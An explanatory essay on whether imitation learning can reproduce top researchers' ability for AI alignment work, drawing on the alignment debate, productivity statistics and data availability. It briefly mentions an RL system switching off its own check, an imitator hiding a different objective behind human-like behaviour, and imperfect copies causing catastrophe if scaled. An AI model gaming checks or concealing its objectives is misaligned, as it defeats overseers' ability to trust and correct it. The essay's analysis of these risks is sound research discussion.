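# Can imitation learning reproduce the research ability of the best experts?

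## What is the proposal to copy the best researchers by imitation?

Imitation learning trains an AI system to predict and reproduce what people did, without scoring the results. Every large language model starts from a version of it. Some researchers who worry about the dangers of advanced AI have suggested going further by recording careful, capable people at work, training a system to do what they would do next, and running many fast copies of it on the problems that make advanced AI dangerous. The main one is alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. The plan looks best if the people recorded are the strongest researchers alive. It is an open question whether imitation can reach their level or stops at ordinary competence.

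### Predicting the next step

In an invented example, a researcher training a neural network writes in her log that the training run became unstable overnight, that she lowered the learning rate (the setting for how far the network changes at each update), and that the run became unstable again. Developers feed the log up to this point into a model, which assigns a probability to each thing she might do next: 60% that she lowers the learning rate once more, 20% that she restarts from a different random starting point, 15% that she asks a colleague, and 5% that she opens the batch of data the network was processing when it failed.

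In fact she opened the batch and found a corrupted file. Training compares the forecast with the record and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, so that it gives opening the batch a little more probability in similar situations. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened, which is about 3.0 for a step it put at 5% and about 0.5 for a step it put at 60%. After many such corrections, the developers can let the model write the next entry itself, add it to the log, and continue from there. Each recorded piece of behavior used as a training example, whether a log, a proof or a paper, is called a demonstration.

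This procedure works the same way whether or not opening the batch was a good idea. If she had wasted a week on five more learning rates, the corrections would have pushed the model toward doing that instead.

Reward optimization instead trains a system to produce whatever earns a high score, usually by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the system tries things and training makes it repeat what scored well. In the example, the model would propose its own fixes, a program would run them and check whether the network stayed stable, and training would make the successful fixes more likely. This doesn't require the researcher's log. The system can find fixes that no person has thought of, but it can also find unwanted ones, such as switching off the check.

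Developers of language models use both imitation and RL, in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a model learns to predict a vast body of text, most of it by people of every level of ability. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which fine-tuning uses demonstrations and a further stage of RL uses rewards from people's preferences and automatic checkers. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all cutting-edge language models as RL agents that a penalty holds close to a purely predictive "base policy", though it shows that the penalty can fail to restrain the agent when the base policy is a Bayesian predictor. Because leading commercial models are trained with RL as well as imitation,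 they are not examples of what imitation does by itself.

Pure imitation means training only on human-produced data. Developers can select, label or weight the examples, but cannot score the system's own attempts.

### The optimistic case

In a short post, *Just Imitate Humans?* (2019), Michael Cohen asks whether enough human-imitating programs could stop anyone from building a dangerous artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities as broad as a person's. To gather data, he proposes putting a group of people in a house with a computer, showing them images, videos and audio files, and letting them respond at the keyboard. The model would predict their keystrokes as actions and treat everything that happens between keystrokes as observation. Once the model of the group was good enough, it would be frozen and run. Cohen is optimistic because such programs could run much faster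 than a human thinks and there could be very many of them.

Cohen wants the people in the house to be "happy humans who earnestly try to follow instructions", not eminent experts. The job he has in mind is global coordination and preventive policing, where speed and numbers plausibly matter more than brilliance. The same method could be used with leading scientists, but the original proposal did not depend on them.

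Cohen and Hutter (2025) later made the full safety argument in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, published in *AI Magazine*. They argue that an advanced imitator would very likely not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people in that position would accept human extinction. An imitator that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation on two counts and easy to tell from a human, whereas an advanced imitator should be a good imitation. They think anyone who concludes otherwise should carefully defend every step. They contrast imitators with reinforcement learners and similar planning systems, which developers train "to be as competent as possible, not as human-like as possible".

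The part about control seems weaker than the part about extinction. No human has taken over the world, but no human has had a realistic chance to, so history offers little evidence of what people would do with one. A single imitator with ordinary human powers would be in the same position as those people, but the plan calls for something like a million copies running at a thousand times human speed. The argument is probably strongest for modest numbers of imitators working on tasks that people already do.

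### Why the plan depends on the level reached

Cohen and Hutter's argument would hold just as well for a copy of a mediocre scientist, so it doesn't show whether the copies would be very useful. Joe Carlsmith (2025) sets a demanding standard for usefulness in the fifth essay of the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*. The AI must safely do all the thinking involved in alignment research "at or above the level of top human experts". Following Jan Leike, another alignment researcher, Carlsmith calls such a system an "alignment MVP", after the software term "minimum viable product".

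The reason for the bar is that if human researchers, given enough time, could work out how to build a safe superintelligence, systems as good as the best of them could too, and sooner, since human experts are slow and scarce. If the best humans could not, systems that merely match them would offer a speed-up but no deeper advantage, as Carlsmith notes. The success of the best people is no evidence that a weaker system, such as one at the level of the median researcher, would succeed, however fast it runs, unless large numbers of copies can make up for the missing ability.

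If the copy is less able than the expert, the harm depends on how well people can check its work. Carlsmith separates empirical alignment research, where experiments expose many mistakes, from conceptual research, where people test ideas mainly by thinking and arguing about them. A middling researcher who proposes bad experiments wastes time and computing power. A plausible but wrong argument that a system is safe may do much more harm, because people have a poor record of settling such arguments. Adding more ordinary reviewers may not help. Carlsmith doubts that a giant team of average online workers could judge a new piece of string theory, even with the task broken into small parts.

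Carlsmith considers imitation as a possible source of trust in work that is hard to check. If training on enough of the output of a top alignment researcher, Bob, yields a system that acts like Bob even where nobody can grade the results, that would be a "fast path" to the bar. Carlsmith calls it a very open question whether this works in principle, without access to Bob's thoughts, or in practice, with the amount of Bob's work that exists. He thinks experiments on how such systems behave could do much to answer it. He is particularly worried about data, because alignment is a young field with few experts and few examples of good work, and he has no special remedy for this.

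Carlsmith expects that any AI able to escape human control could also do alignment research at the top human level, and that getting it to do that work safely is the harder part. If he is right, imitation would be an alternative to systems that already have the ability, and its advantage would be that people have more reason to trust what it produces.

### The objection that the copies would come too late

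Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk, thinks the plan fails on timing. In a 2021 exchange under Evan Hubinger's post *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment*, the commenter Edouard Harris restated the idea using his own example of Bob, a smart man whom people trust to want the best for humanity. If Bob's brain could run as software at a million times its normal speed, he would have a million years to find a solution in the last year before AGI arrived. Nobody can copy a brain like that, but perhaps a model trained on what Bob sees and does could stand in for it.

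Yudkowsky answered that a copy of Bob faithful enough for this would not exist "until many years after the world otherwise ends". He said the copies available sooner would be imperfect, and would kill everyone if people scaled them up to do vast amounts of work. Harris reasoned that copying a person that accurately is much harder than building an AGI the easiest way, so somebody else would have built one the easy way several years earlier. Yudkowsky agreed that this was close to his view.

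A commenter under *Just Imitate Humans?* made a similar case in 2019. The commenter argued that an AGI can model people coarsely whenever the task allows it, whereas an imitator has to reproduce them in detail, including quirks and biases that matter to neither safety nor ability. Cohen replied that the two problems looked about equally hard. A reinforcement learner must model the world, including the people in it, and a system trying to take over the world must understand how clever people would resist. He suggested that the crux might be whether a system can be dangerous without a good model of human strategic thinking. If it can, the dangerous system probably comes first. Otherwise, the imitator has a chance of keeping up.

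In his reply to Yudkowsky, Hubinger agreed that the objection works against straightforward imitation. He would not consider a model safe to scale up just because it behaves like Bob, since it may have acquired some other objective that happens to produce Bob-like behavior during training. He proposed aiming for a system whose objective concerns only its next action, never the long-run consequences, and developing ways to verify that training had produced it. If this works, it deals with the danger from imperfect copies. It does much less to solve the problem of timing, and Hubinger set aside whether even an ideal version would be competitive. John Wentworth was more hopeful in the same thread, arguing that accurately simulated alignment researchers would have prospects no worse than the real ones.

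Developers did later take the quicker route and train their best models on reward. But every one of those models was built on a predictor of mostly human text, which fits poorly with the idea that modeling people would come late and be expensive. A general predictor of text is still far from a faithful copy of Bob. The objection therefore still mostly holds against plans that need a near-perfect copy of one person, but is somewhat weaker against plans that can use a rougher one.

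### Three different targets

Discussions of the plan tend to slide between three things that an imitator might reproduce.

One is the typical researcher in the data. Given only the opening of the log in the example above, a well-trained model spreads its probability over what all the people who write such logs would do. A sample from it is like the work of someone drawn at random from that group, usually ordinary and occasionally excellent. Cohen's household is a small, hand-picked group of this kind.

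Another option is to imitate a named individual, such as Carlsmith's Bob. The model then has to continue the log as that person would, which requires either a lot of their work or some way of getting a general model to imitate them. Choosing the person is also a problem, because alignment researchers disagree about whose research is any good. Carlsmith asks who decides which experts count as "top".

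The third target is an ideal researcher who has one scientist's intuition and another's rigor, and who never has a bad day. No such researcher has existed, so the model would have to extrapolate from flawed demonstrations. Collecting only the flawless parts of real researchers' work would also be hard. Cohen and Hutter remark, in a different context, that people usually cannot tell whether an action was planned in the best possible way, and they see no clear method for building a dataset of only actions planned that way.

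The strength of the optimistic case depends on which target the model imitates. The safety argument requires a good imitation to be hard to distinguish from real people. It therefore applies to the crowd and to Bob, but not to the ideal researcher, whose behavior nobody has observed. The crowd probably falls short of Carlsmith's bar unless its members are exceptional. Bob could satisfy both requirements, but he is also the target with the least data.

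### The steps from imitation to reward

Developers can get better work out of an imitator in several ways, some of which introduce reward under another name. The table orders these methods by how far they depart from pure imitation.

| Step | What developers do | What receives a score | Pure imitation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting data | Train only on chosen people or works | Human work | Yes |
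| Labeling data | Attach an author or quality grade to each example, then ask for output that fits a high grade | Human work | Yes |
| Low temperature | Set the trained model to choose its most probable output more often | Nothing | Yes |
| Choosing among many outputs | Draw several answers and keep the best | The system's answers, after training | Borderline |
| Inferring a reward from demonstrations | Score the system's attempts by their likeness to the demonstrations, and train on that score | The system's attempts | Borderline |
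| Distillation from an RL-trained model | Train one model to imitate the outputs of another that learned from reward | The other model's attempts, earlier on | Borderline |
| Reinforcement learning | Train on the scores of the system's own attempts | The system's attempts | No |

A low temperature doesn't affect the definition, but it can be bad for research because it favors common choices, which helps only when those choices are also good. At a temperature of 0.5, a model squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to one. In the example, the probability of lowering the learning rate again rises from 60% to about 85%, while the probability of opening the batch, which was the right move, falls from 5% to 0.6%.

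Choosing among many outputs can recover a good move that the model rarely makes. If each draw has a 5% chance of including the decision to open the batch, sixteen independent draws will include it at least once about 56% of the time. Someone still has to recognize it. Selection leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the model is still a pure imitator, but the model and its selector together are more than an imitator. If a leading scientist makes the selection, some of the ability belongs to the scientist. If developers then train the model on the winning answers, they are doing reward optimization.

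Wiliński and colleagues tested both this step and the next one, using a reward inferred from demonstrations. They trained a simple classifier to tell the demonstrations from a model's own answers by eight features, such as helpfulness, length and topic, and scored each answer by its similarity to the demonstrations. Using the score to pick one answer out of sixteen gave a modest gain: the chosen answer beat a random alternative in 58% of the comparisons that produced a winner. The score helped more as a reward for RL. A small model that had only been fine-tuned on 4,000 demonstrations beat its original version 79% of the time, and further training on the inferred reward raised that to 86%. So the demonstrations contained some usable information that plain imitation had not captured, at least for answering everyday questions, which is very different from doing research. Training on this reward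 is a borderline case of imitation because the standard comes entirely from the demonstrations, but the system learns from scores on its own attempts.

The "expert" demonstrations in that experiment came from GPT-5.1, a commercial language model, so the fine-tuning was a case of distillation, which has become common. Nathan Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that humans were once the only source of good enough training answers, but that models improved until they could write the data far more cheaply. A student model trained this way only imitates, but if its teacher learned from reward, the student may pick up skills that no human demonstrated and that imitating people alone might never have produced. A strong student is therefore poor evidence of how far imitating people can go.

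## How much better are the best researchers than competent ones?

If the best researchers were only a little better than competent ones, an imitator with ordinary skills would be close to the standard that Carlsmith sets. Studies going back a century have mostly found that a few people produce a very large share of scientific results, but their conclusions differ on how much of this comes from ability. Almost all count papers or citations, because nobody has a direct measure of how good a researcher is.

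### Counting papers

In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka counted the papers that chemists had published between 1907 and 1916. He found that the number of authors with n papers is roughly proportional to 1/n², so for every 100 authors with one paper, there are about 25 with two, 11 with three and one with ten. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed, meaning that a few cases lie far above the typical one and account for much of the total.

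Lotka's law predicts too many highly prolific authors. Smolinsky (2015), in *Discrete power law with exponential cutoff and Lotka's Law*, got a much better fit to Lotka's data on 6,891 chemists by adding a term that makes very high counts rarer. For every million authors with one paper, the best-fitting plain law predicts about 117 with exactly a hundred papers, and the corrected law predicts about 42. Bensman and Smolinsky (2017) point out that Lotka had also left the most prolific authors out of his fit. Output remains very uneven even after the correction, since the counts in Lotka's data run from 1 to 346.

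Research output may follow a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of output follows a bell curve, rather than Lotka's law. The careers organization 80,000 Hours notes in *How much do people differ in productivity* (2021) that the two are hard to tell apart statistically. The log-normal is attractive partly because it has a simple explanation.

### Many abilities multiplied

William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, offered that explanation in 1957, after finding roughly log-normal output in several laboratories. He argued that a researcher has to get past a series of hurdles to publish a paper. The researcher must think of a good problem, be able to work on it, recognize a worthwhile result, decide when to stop and write up, write adequately, profit from criticism, submit the paper, and persist with the changes a journal wants. If p₁ to p₈ are the researcher's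 chances of clearing each hurdle, then

output ∝ p₁ × p₂ × … × p₈.

The logarithm of the product is a sum, and a sum of many independent quantities tends toward a bell curve, so output tends toward a log-normal distribution. Someone 50% better than a colleague at all eight steps would produce about 26 times as much (1.5⁸).

Such people need not be extremely rare. Suppose that the logarithm of each ability follows a bell curve, that one researcher in six is at least 50% above the median in each ability, and that the abilities are independent. About one researcher in 320 would then produce at least 26 times the median output, through various combinations of strengths. If the abilities are positively correlated, there would be more.

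An ecologist's essay, *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, points out that because the steps multiply, being very bad at one of them makes total output low. A system trained by imitation that was 50% better than a typical researcher at all eight steps would produce about 26 times as much. If it were only a tenth as good as that researcher at choosing problems, but still 50% better at the other seven steps, it would produce about 1.7 times as much.

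Shockley did not measure the eight abilities separately, and other models that multiply factors together fit some data better. Zener (1970) put an upper limit on each factor and reported that this version fit the publication records of 1,539 clinical chemists, while the log-normal distribution did not. With these limits, the tail of the distribution ends at the best possible researcher, who is at the maximum on every factor.

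### Ability and luck in a single paper

Counting papers gives a landmark and a routine note equal weight. In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016) measured each paper's impact by its citations in the ten years after publication. Their main sample was 2,887 physicists who had published in the *Physical Review* journals over at least twenty years.

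They started with a model of pure chance, in which all physicists draw their papers from the same pool and differ only in how many they draw. This gave the wrong relation between how much people published and how well their best paper did. It also failed to explain why the authors of the most cited papers tended to have well-cited papers throughout their careers. So they gave each scientist a fixed personal factor:

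citations = Q × p.

Here p is luck, drawn for each paper from the same distribution for every scientist, and Q is a scientist's constant ability to turn a project into a cited paper. Sinatra and colleagues estimated Q by averaging the logarithm of citations across a scientist's papers, so one very highly cited paper has little effect on the estimate.

The model passed several tests. Dividing each scientist's citations by that scientist's Q made the very different individual records fall on a single curve. For 95% of the 823 physicists with at least 50 papers, Q differed between the first and second halves of the career by no more than chance would produce. Ranking physicists by Q picked out Nobel laureates better than ranking them by total citations, best paper or number of papers. Similar results held in six other disciplines.

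They estimated the variance of log Q at 0.21, which puts a one-in-a-thousand physicist at about four times the typical Q. The variance of log p was 0.93, so a one-in-a-hundred stroke of luck multiplies a paper's citations by about nine. A single paper is therefore weak evidence of its author's Q, but differences in Q matter over a career. A physicist with a Q of 1.2 has to write at least 100 papers to expect one with 30 citations, while a physicist with a Q of 10 can expect one with 250 citations from 100 papers. If the log-normal curve still holds at such extremes, a physicist with the typical Q of 2.5 would need more than 10,000 papers to expect one with 250 citations.

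A factor of four is much smaller than Shockley's factor of 26, but Q leaves out differences in how many papers researchers publish. The sample also includes only people who lasted twenty years in physics, so it excludes many weaker researchers.

Luck explains less of the variance in broader samples. *Success and luck in creative careers* (Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra, 2019) applied the same model to 1.2 million scientists and attributed between 52% (theoretical computer science) and 56% (astronomy) of the variance in log impact to luck. For the 2,887 physicists the figure works out at about 82%, probably because long-serving physicists resemble one another more than scientists in general do. "Luck" in these models covers everything that varies from one paper to the next, including an unusually good choice of problem.

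Sinatra and colleagues found that a scientist's most cited paper is equally likely to fall anywhere in the sequence of their papers. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, and John Fenn won one for work he published late in life, after Yale had made him retire. Most top papers appear in the first twenty years of a career, but only because most scientists write more papers then. If a great paper comes from the same process as its author's other papers, plus luck, then the lesser papers are also useful demonstrations for imitation learning.

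*Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024) confirms the rule in every sample except careers lined up by the date of tenure. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) accepts that the Q model explains differences between scientists but shows that it does not capture how impact changes within a career. These exceptions are a reason to select training data by when in their career a researcher did the work, as well as by who did it.

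### Can fame produce the same pattern?

Sinatra and colleagues say that the origin of Q is unknown and that it could partly reflect a scientist's education, institution or field. Q could also reflect cumulative advantage, in which early success leads to more success. If a paper's chance of a new citation rises with the number it already has, a few papers will collect far more citations than the rest even if all of them started equal. In 1976 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price showed that such a process can produce an inverse-square law like Lotka's.

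*Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (Simkin, 2021) adds author fame to Price's process, which alone does not explain why the same people keep writing highly cited papers. Simkin simulated 1,000 equally talented scientists with 25 papers each. Later authors mostly copied citations from earlier reference lists, and they were more likely to copy a citation if its author was already highly cited. In over half the simulations, at least one scientist had three or more of the 25 most cited papers. Simkin puts the probability of this under pure chance at 0.2%. The simulation also roughly reproduced the distributions that Sinatra and colleagues had explained by Q.

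Simkin's earlier work on misprints that spread between reference lists suggested that authors copy about 80% of their citations from other papers. A fake paper that a publisher made up to illustrate its reference style collected 400 citations.

Quasi-experimental evidence also supports cumulative advantage in funding. Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt (2018) compared young Dutch scientists who had narrowly won an early grant with those who had narrowly missed it. Reviewers had scored the two groups about equally, but the winners received more than twice as much research money over the next eight years.

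Simkin's model has all papers appear at the same moment, so it doesn't represent careers and cannot explain why a scientist's best paper falls at a random position among their papers. If a paper's success depended mostly on its author's fame, papers written after a scientist's greatest success should do noticeably better than those before it. Sinatra and colleagues found no such rise. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the fame theory, though not decisive, since fame can also bring new readers to older papers.

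Prizes offer another check on citation counts. Simkin looked for winners of the Abel Prize, one of the highest honors in mathematics, in a list of the 100,000 most cited scientists. Only 6 of 22 were on it, and Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, was not. But fewer than 1% of mathematicians are on the list, so Abel winners are about thirty times as likely as other mathematicians to appear. Citations seem to carry information about ability but miss many of the best people, so a developer who chose demonstrations by citation count would leave out researchers such as Wiles.

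Deaths of leading scientists come closer to showing what a star contributes. In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang followed the coauthors of 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly. The coauthors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover, so the stars had supplied something their colleagues could not easily replace. The pattern of losses suggested that this was ideas more than social connections.

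Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin later looked at whole fields in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). After a star's death, collaborators published less in the field but outsiders published more. The outsiders drew on different earlier work, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Some of the star's dominance apparently came from other capable people staying away. Together, the two studies suggest that the star's ability is real and that reputation exaggerates it, though neither measures that ability.

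### What sets outlier researchers apart

Several of Shockley's hurdles, such as choosing good problems and persisting after rejection, are plausible, but the evidence for them is often anecdotal. For example, according to the essay on Shockley, the person with the most grants at one university had also had the most applications rejected. That may show the value of persistence, but anyone who applies more often will get more grants and more rejections.

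*Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) reviewed data on 34,839 top performers, including Nobel laureates, Olympic champions, leading chess players and composers, and found that early stars and adult stars are mostly different people. For example, the ten best chess players under 14 and the ten best adults in later years are nearly 90% different people. Compared with adults just below them, the very best had typically progressed more slowly when young and practiced a wider range of disciplines. Charles Darwin fits this pattern, but the mathematician Terence Tao, a famous prodigy, is an exception.

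The 90% figure makes early ability look less useful than it is, because it counts everyone who belongs to only one of the two groups. Among athletes, 18% of those who competed internationally as juniors later did so as adults, which is far above the chances of a child picked at random.

The finding about slow starters has a more serious problem. If people can reach the top through early brilliance, broad training or a mixture of the two, those who got there without early brilliance must have had plenty of something else. Early brilliance and broad training will then seem to work against each other among the elite, even if both help everyone. Michel Nivard, quoted in the Punditokraterne blog post *Selektions bias* (2025), argues that early and adult performance can be positively related in the whole population but negatively related among the elite. *Studying the Best Can Mislead* raises the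 same objection to research on expertise in general. The comparison shows that people can become great after a slow start, but not that a slow start or broad training causes greatness.

Training also matters, though it is hard to separate from talent. In *True Genius* (2002), a biography of John Bardeen, the only person to win two Nobel Prizes in physics, Lillian Hoddeson writes that such talent is probably partly genetic. She adds that people of rather ordinary ability have reached master level in chess or music after about ten years of the right training, and that Bardeen immersed himself in mathematics from an early age. Many laureates trained under other laureates, and may have learned skills from them that papers leave out.

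### Degree or kind

None of these studies settles whether the best researchers do the same things as competent ones, only faster and with fewer errors, or take steps that others don't. In the example of the unstable training run, a researcher who is better only in degree might open the faulty batch of data on the first day instead of the fourth. One who differs in kind might ask a question about the failure that none of her colleagues would have asked, and build a new method on the answer.

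The Q model supports the view that the best scientists differ from others in degree rather than kind. Once Q is divided out, everyone's citation record follows the same curve, and a low-Q scientist could in principle match any paper's citation count with enough luck. A separate study found that Nobel laureates and ordinary scientists "share remarkably similar career patterns", though with some differences, according to Northwestern University's *Nobel prizewinners have different career patterns than peers* (2020). Alfred Russel Wallace also thought of natural selection independently of Darwin, but he was hardly an average naturalist. And citation counts cannot distinguish a paper that ten other groups would have written within a year from one that nobody else would have written for decades.

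A small advantage can also make new steps possible. Suppose an advance requires seeing how several facts fit together, and ten facts might be relevant. Someone who can keep three facts in mind at once can examine 120 combinations of three. Someone who can keep four in mind can also examine 210 combinations of four, which the first person could do only with the help of notes or a colleague.

How much an imitator gains from more computing power depends on how often competent researchers take the step it needs. If they take it 5% of the time, a few dozen samples will usually include it. If they take it once in ten million times, an even chance of seeing it requires about seven million samples, and if they never take it, it may not appear at all.

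Over a long project, a difference in degree can also become almost a difference in kind. If one researcher chooses well 90% of the time and another 50% of the time, the first will make twenty choices without a mistake about 12% of the time, and the second about once in a million attempts. The gap is much smaller in work where people can recognize a mistake soon after making it, because the weaker researcher can then go back and try again.

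## How much exceptional research work has been recorded?

A model trained by imitation has to learn from demonstrations how the best researchers differ from competent ones, whether in degree or in kind. Leading researchers have left few demonstrations by the standards of language-model training, and most are finished papers. Records of these researchers at work are much rarer.

### A career in tokens

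Language models process text as tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. A very productive researcher might publish 300 papers of 10,000 tokens each, or 3 million tokens. That is about 0.00002% of a training set of 15 trillion tokens. Two hundred such researchers would supply 600 million tokens, or 0.004%.

Published figures can replace these assumptions. Fifteen trillion training tokens was about right for 2025, when the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) described a model trained on 15.5 trillion. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports more than 32 trillion. Papers are a little shorter than the example assumes. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports 240 billion tokens from 28.7 million scientific documents, or about 8,400 tokens each. At 8,400 tokens per paper and 32 trillion training tokens, one career comes to 2.5 million tokens, or one part in 13 million of the training data, and 200 careers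 come to 0.0016%.

Scientific writing of any quality is a small part of the data. In the training set for an earlier model in the same family, academic papers made up about 2% of the 3.9 trillion tokens and web pages over 95% (*2 OLMo 2 Furious*, 2025). Some of the newer growth is text generated by AI models. Such text makes up almost half of the 22 trillion tokens used for the K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), and a developer limited to pure imitation would have to leave it out.

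The percentages matter less than they seem to, because developers can give chosen texts more weight. Olmo 3, for example, had a second training stage with 100 billion tokens of selected data. Adding the 200 careers to a stage of that size would raise their share to about 0.5%, roughly 300 times what it was, but would not increase the number of different examples. One career of 2.5 million tokens is about 1.9 million words, or 125 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. A graduate student could read that in a month and would still be far from matching the researcher's ability.

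Three hundred papers is also a high estimate. Andrew Wiles has published only a few dozen, and in many laboratories students write most of the text published under a famous researcher's name. But the count leaves out what other people have written about the best work. Textbooks and reviews explain a great result many times over, so a model probably learns the result well, but they contain much less about how the discoverer worked.

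### Beyond papers

Other records capture more of the work, but each has a limit that makes it hard to use as training data.

| Record | What it adds to papers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Books and lectures | Explanations of why a method works, sometimes with its history | Authors tidy up the history for teaching |
| Letters | Doubts and half-formed ideas, with dates | Archives keep mainly those of famous people, and most email is private |
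| Notebooks | Daily work, including failures | Few are public, and the entries are terse |
| Blogs and open collaborations | Reasoning in public, with mistakes and replies | Few leading researchers work this way |
| Referee reports | Experts' judgments of other people's work | Most journals keep them confidential |
| Code histories | The order of changes, including some that the programmer later undid | Programmers often save only versions that work |
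| Private laboratory archives | Plans, messages and logs of failed experiments | Only the owner can train on them |

Michael Faraday and Charles Darwin are among the best documented scientists. Faraday's laboratory diary has more than 16,000 numbered entries. In 1862, in one of the last experiments it records, he looked for an effect of magnetism on the light from a flame and found none. Pieter Zeeman found the effect in 1896 with better equipment and won a Nobel Prize. Darwin left the notebooks in which he worked out natural selection, and scholars have catalogued about 15,000 letters to and from him. These are excellent records of two people, but an imitator trained on them would learn 19th-century science.

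Mathematics has some modern examples. In 2009 Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, invited readers of his blog to work together in the comments on finding a new proof of a known theorem. Their false starts are still visible there. In machine learning, some conferences publish referee reports even for papers they reject. The K2 Team released its models along with 380 saved intermediate versions and the logs of 58 training runs. Such logs record what a team ran, but not its discussions about what to run.

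AI companies probably hold the most complete records of current AI research in their private archives. Each company can train on its own archive, so it might have far more demonstrations of good research than any public estimate suggests. An outside group that wanted to build an imitator for alignment research would have to work without these records.

### Publication keeps the successes

DeepSeek's training runs kept becoming unstable, a problem shared by the researcher in the first section's invented log. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that going back to an earlier saved state helped only for a while. The team traced the problem to extreme values in one type of component and found two techniques that fixed it, though they don't fully understand why these work. A reader cannot tell how many other remedies the team tried, or how long it gave each one before moving on.

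Papers in most fields report what experts concluded but seldom how they chose among the possibilities. Journals prefer results, and researchers gain little by writing up ideas that failed.

This selection can help an imitator choose which method to try first. Suppose researchers try a popular method 90% of the time, and it works in 5% of cases. The other 10% of the time they try an unpopular method, which works in 50% of cases. Out of 1,000 attempts, the popular method produces 45 successes and the unpopular one 50. If only successes are published, an imitator trained on the papers will pick the unpopular method 53% of the time and succeed in about 29% of its attempts. An imitator trained on complete logs will succeed in fewer than 10%, because it will choose methods as often as the researchers did.

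When trained on papers, the imitator still makes a first choice that fails about seven times in ten, and its data contains no example of what an expert does next. The expert might repair the method, switch to the other one or drop the problem. Because the data contains only successes, the imitator will also tend to predict success, and may be slow to detect that something has gone wrong. Complete logs would show both the failure and the expert's response, so notebooks like Faraday's are more useful per page than their small number suggests.

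### Recording researchers at work

Some people in the alignment field have proposed that alignment researchers deliberately make such records by saving the edit histories of their documents, recording their screens, keystrokes and meetings, and sometimes talking through what they are doing. A model trained on edit histories would learn to predict an author's next deletion or insertion, and so learn how a rough idea turns into a finished one. Supporters also hope the data would speed up alignment research without speeding up the rest of AI.

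A researcher who narrated their work for four hours a day, 220 days a year, at an average of 60 words a minute, would produce about 4 million tokens a year. That is more text than in the 300 papers of a long career. Neel Nanda, an alignment researcher who filmed himself working on a small problem, estimated that an hour of normal work would take him 10% to 20% longer if he narrated it.

Privacy is a bigger obstacle than time. A full recording contains unpublished ideas and private remarks, including those of colleagues who may not want to take part, and one leak could expose all of it. People may also work differently when they know they are being recorded.

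Public examples are scarce. The online forum LessWrong has a page called *Research Taste*, with about thirty posts on how to judge which problems to pursue and what to conclude from experiments. One post, by Thomas Kwa and Adrià Garriga-Alonso in 2023, is titled as a research journal and takes six minutes to read. Many of the others give advice, such as how to select projects, which is useful to people but describes research rather than demonstrating it.

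### What AI companies buy from experts

AI companies have obtained far more new material by paying for it. Mercor, which recruits specialists to produce training data, says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, according to iFeng's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is to teach AI to replace them", 2026). On one project, several hundred people wrote sample questions and ideal answers, then listed in detail what made each answer ideal. Each task took hours.

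Some of this is close to a demonstration of research judgment. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* quotes a question for people with doctorates in biology, who had to compare laboratory methods for measuring how DNA variants affect gene activity and recommend one for testing thousands of variants on a budget below $50,000. At least 300 people earned $100 an hour answering such questions, which took about two hours each. If each answer is 1,000 words long, buying as much text as a researcher publishes in a 300-paper career would cost around $380,000, which is very little for a large AI company.

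Buyers also want records of the work itself. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), on the aggressive growth of AI data companies, reports that a record of a user's behavior sells for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan in China. A workplace task with a record of the whole process sells for about 10,000 yuan (roughly $1,400). At that price, 10,000 such tasks would cost about $14 million. Most of the records being sold presumably show office work rather than research.

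The pay suggests that recruiters mostly want competent specialists. Mercor advertises $60 to $70 an hour for people with doctorates in biology or the social sciences, and lists 100 recent hires in biology and 73 in the social sciences. Handshake's *International Math Olympiad Medalists* restricts a job writing problems and assessing AI solutions to medalists in the leading mathematics contest for school students. *Where have the International Math Olympiad Gold Medallists Ended up*, by xquant, indicates that medalists seem to get at most $65 an hour for similar work, including writing proofs for models to learn from. Medalists are very able, but Güllich and colleagues found that early success is an imperfect guide to who will do great research.

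Lawyers can earn much more. Recruiters advertise $400 an hour for attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). In early December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* listed rates for law, medicine and finance ranging from $24 an hour at one firm to $300 at the data company Surge AI. Pay seems to depend more on what a profession charges its other clients than on how rare the skill is in science.

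It is less clear whether top researchers take part. Surge AI invites professors from leading universities to write and review examples that "reflect how experts think, argue, and communicate". Contrary Research, which writes for investors, says Surge's experts include Fields Medalists, but this sounds a lot like marketing and is weak evidence of how many medalists take part or how much they write.

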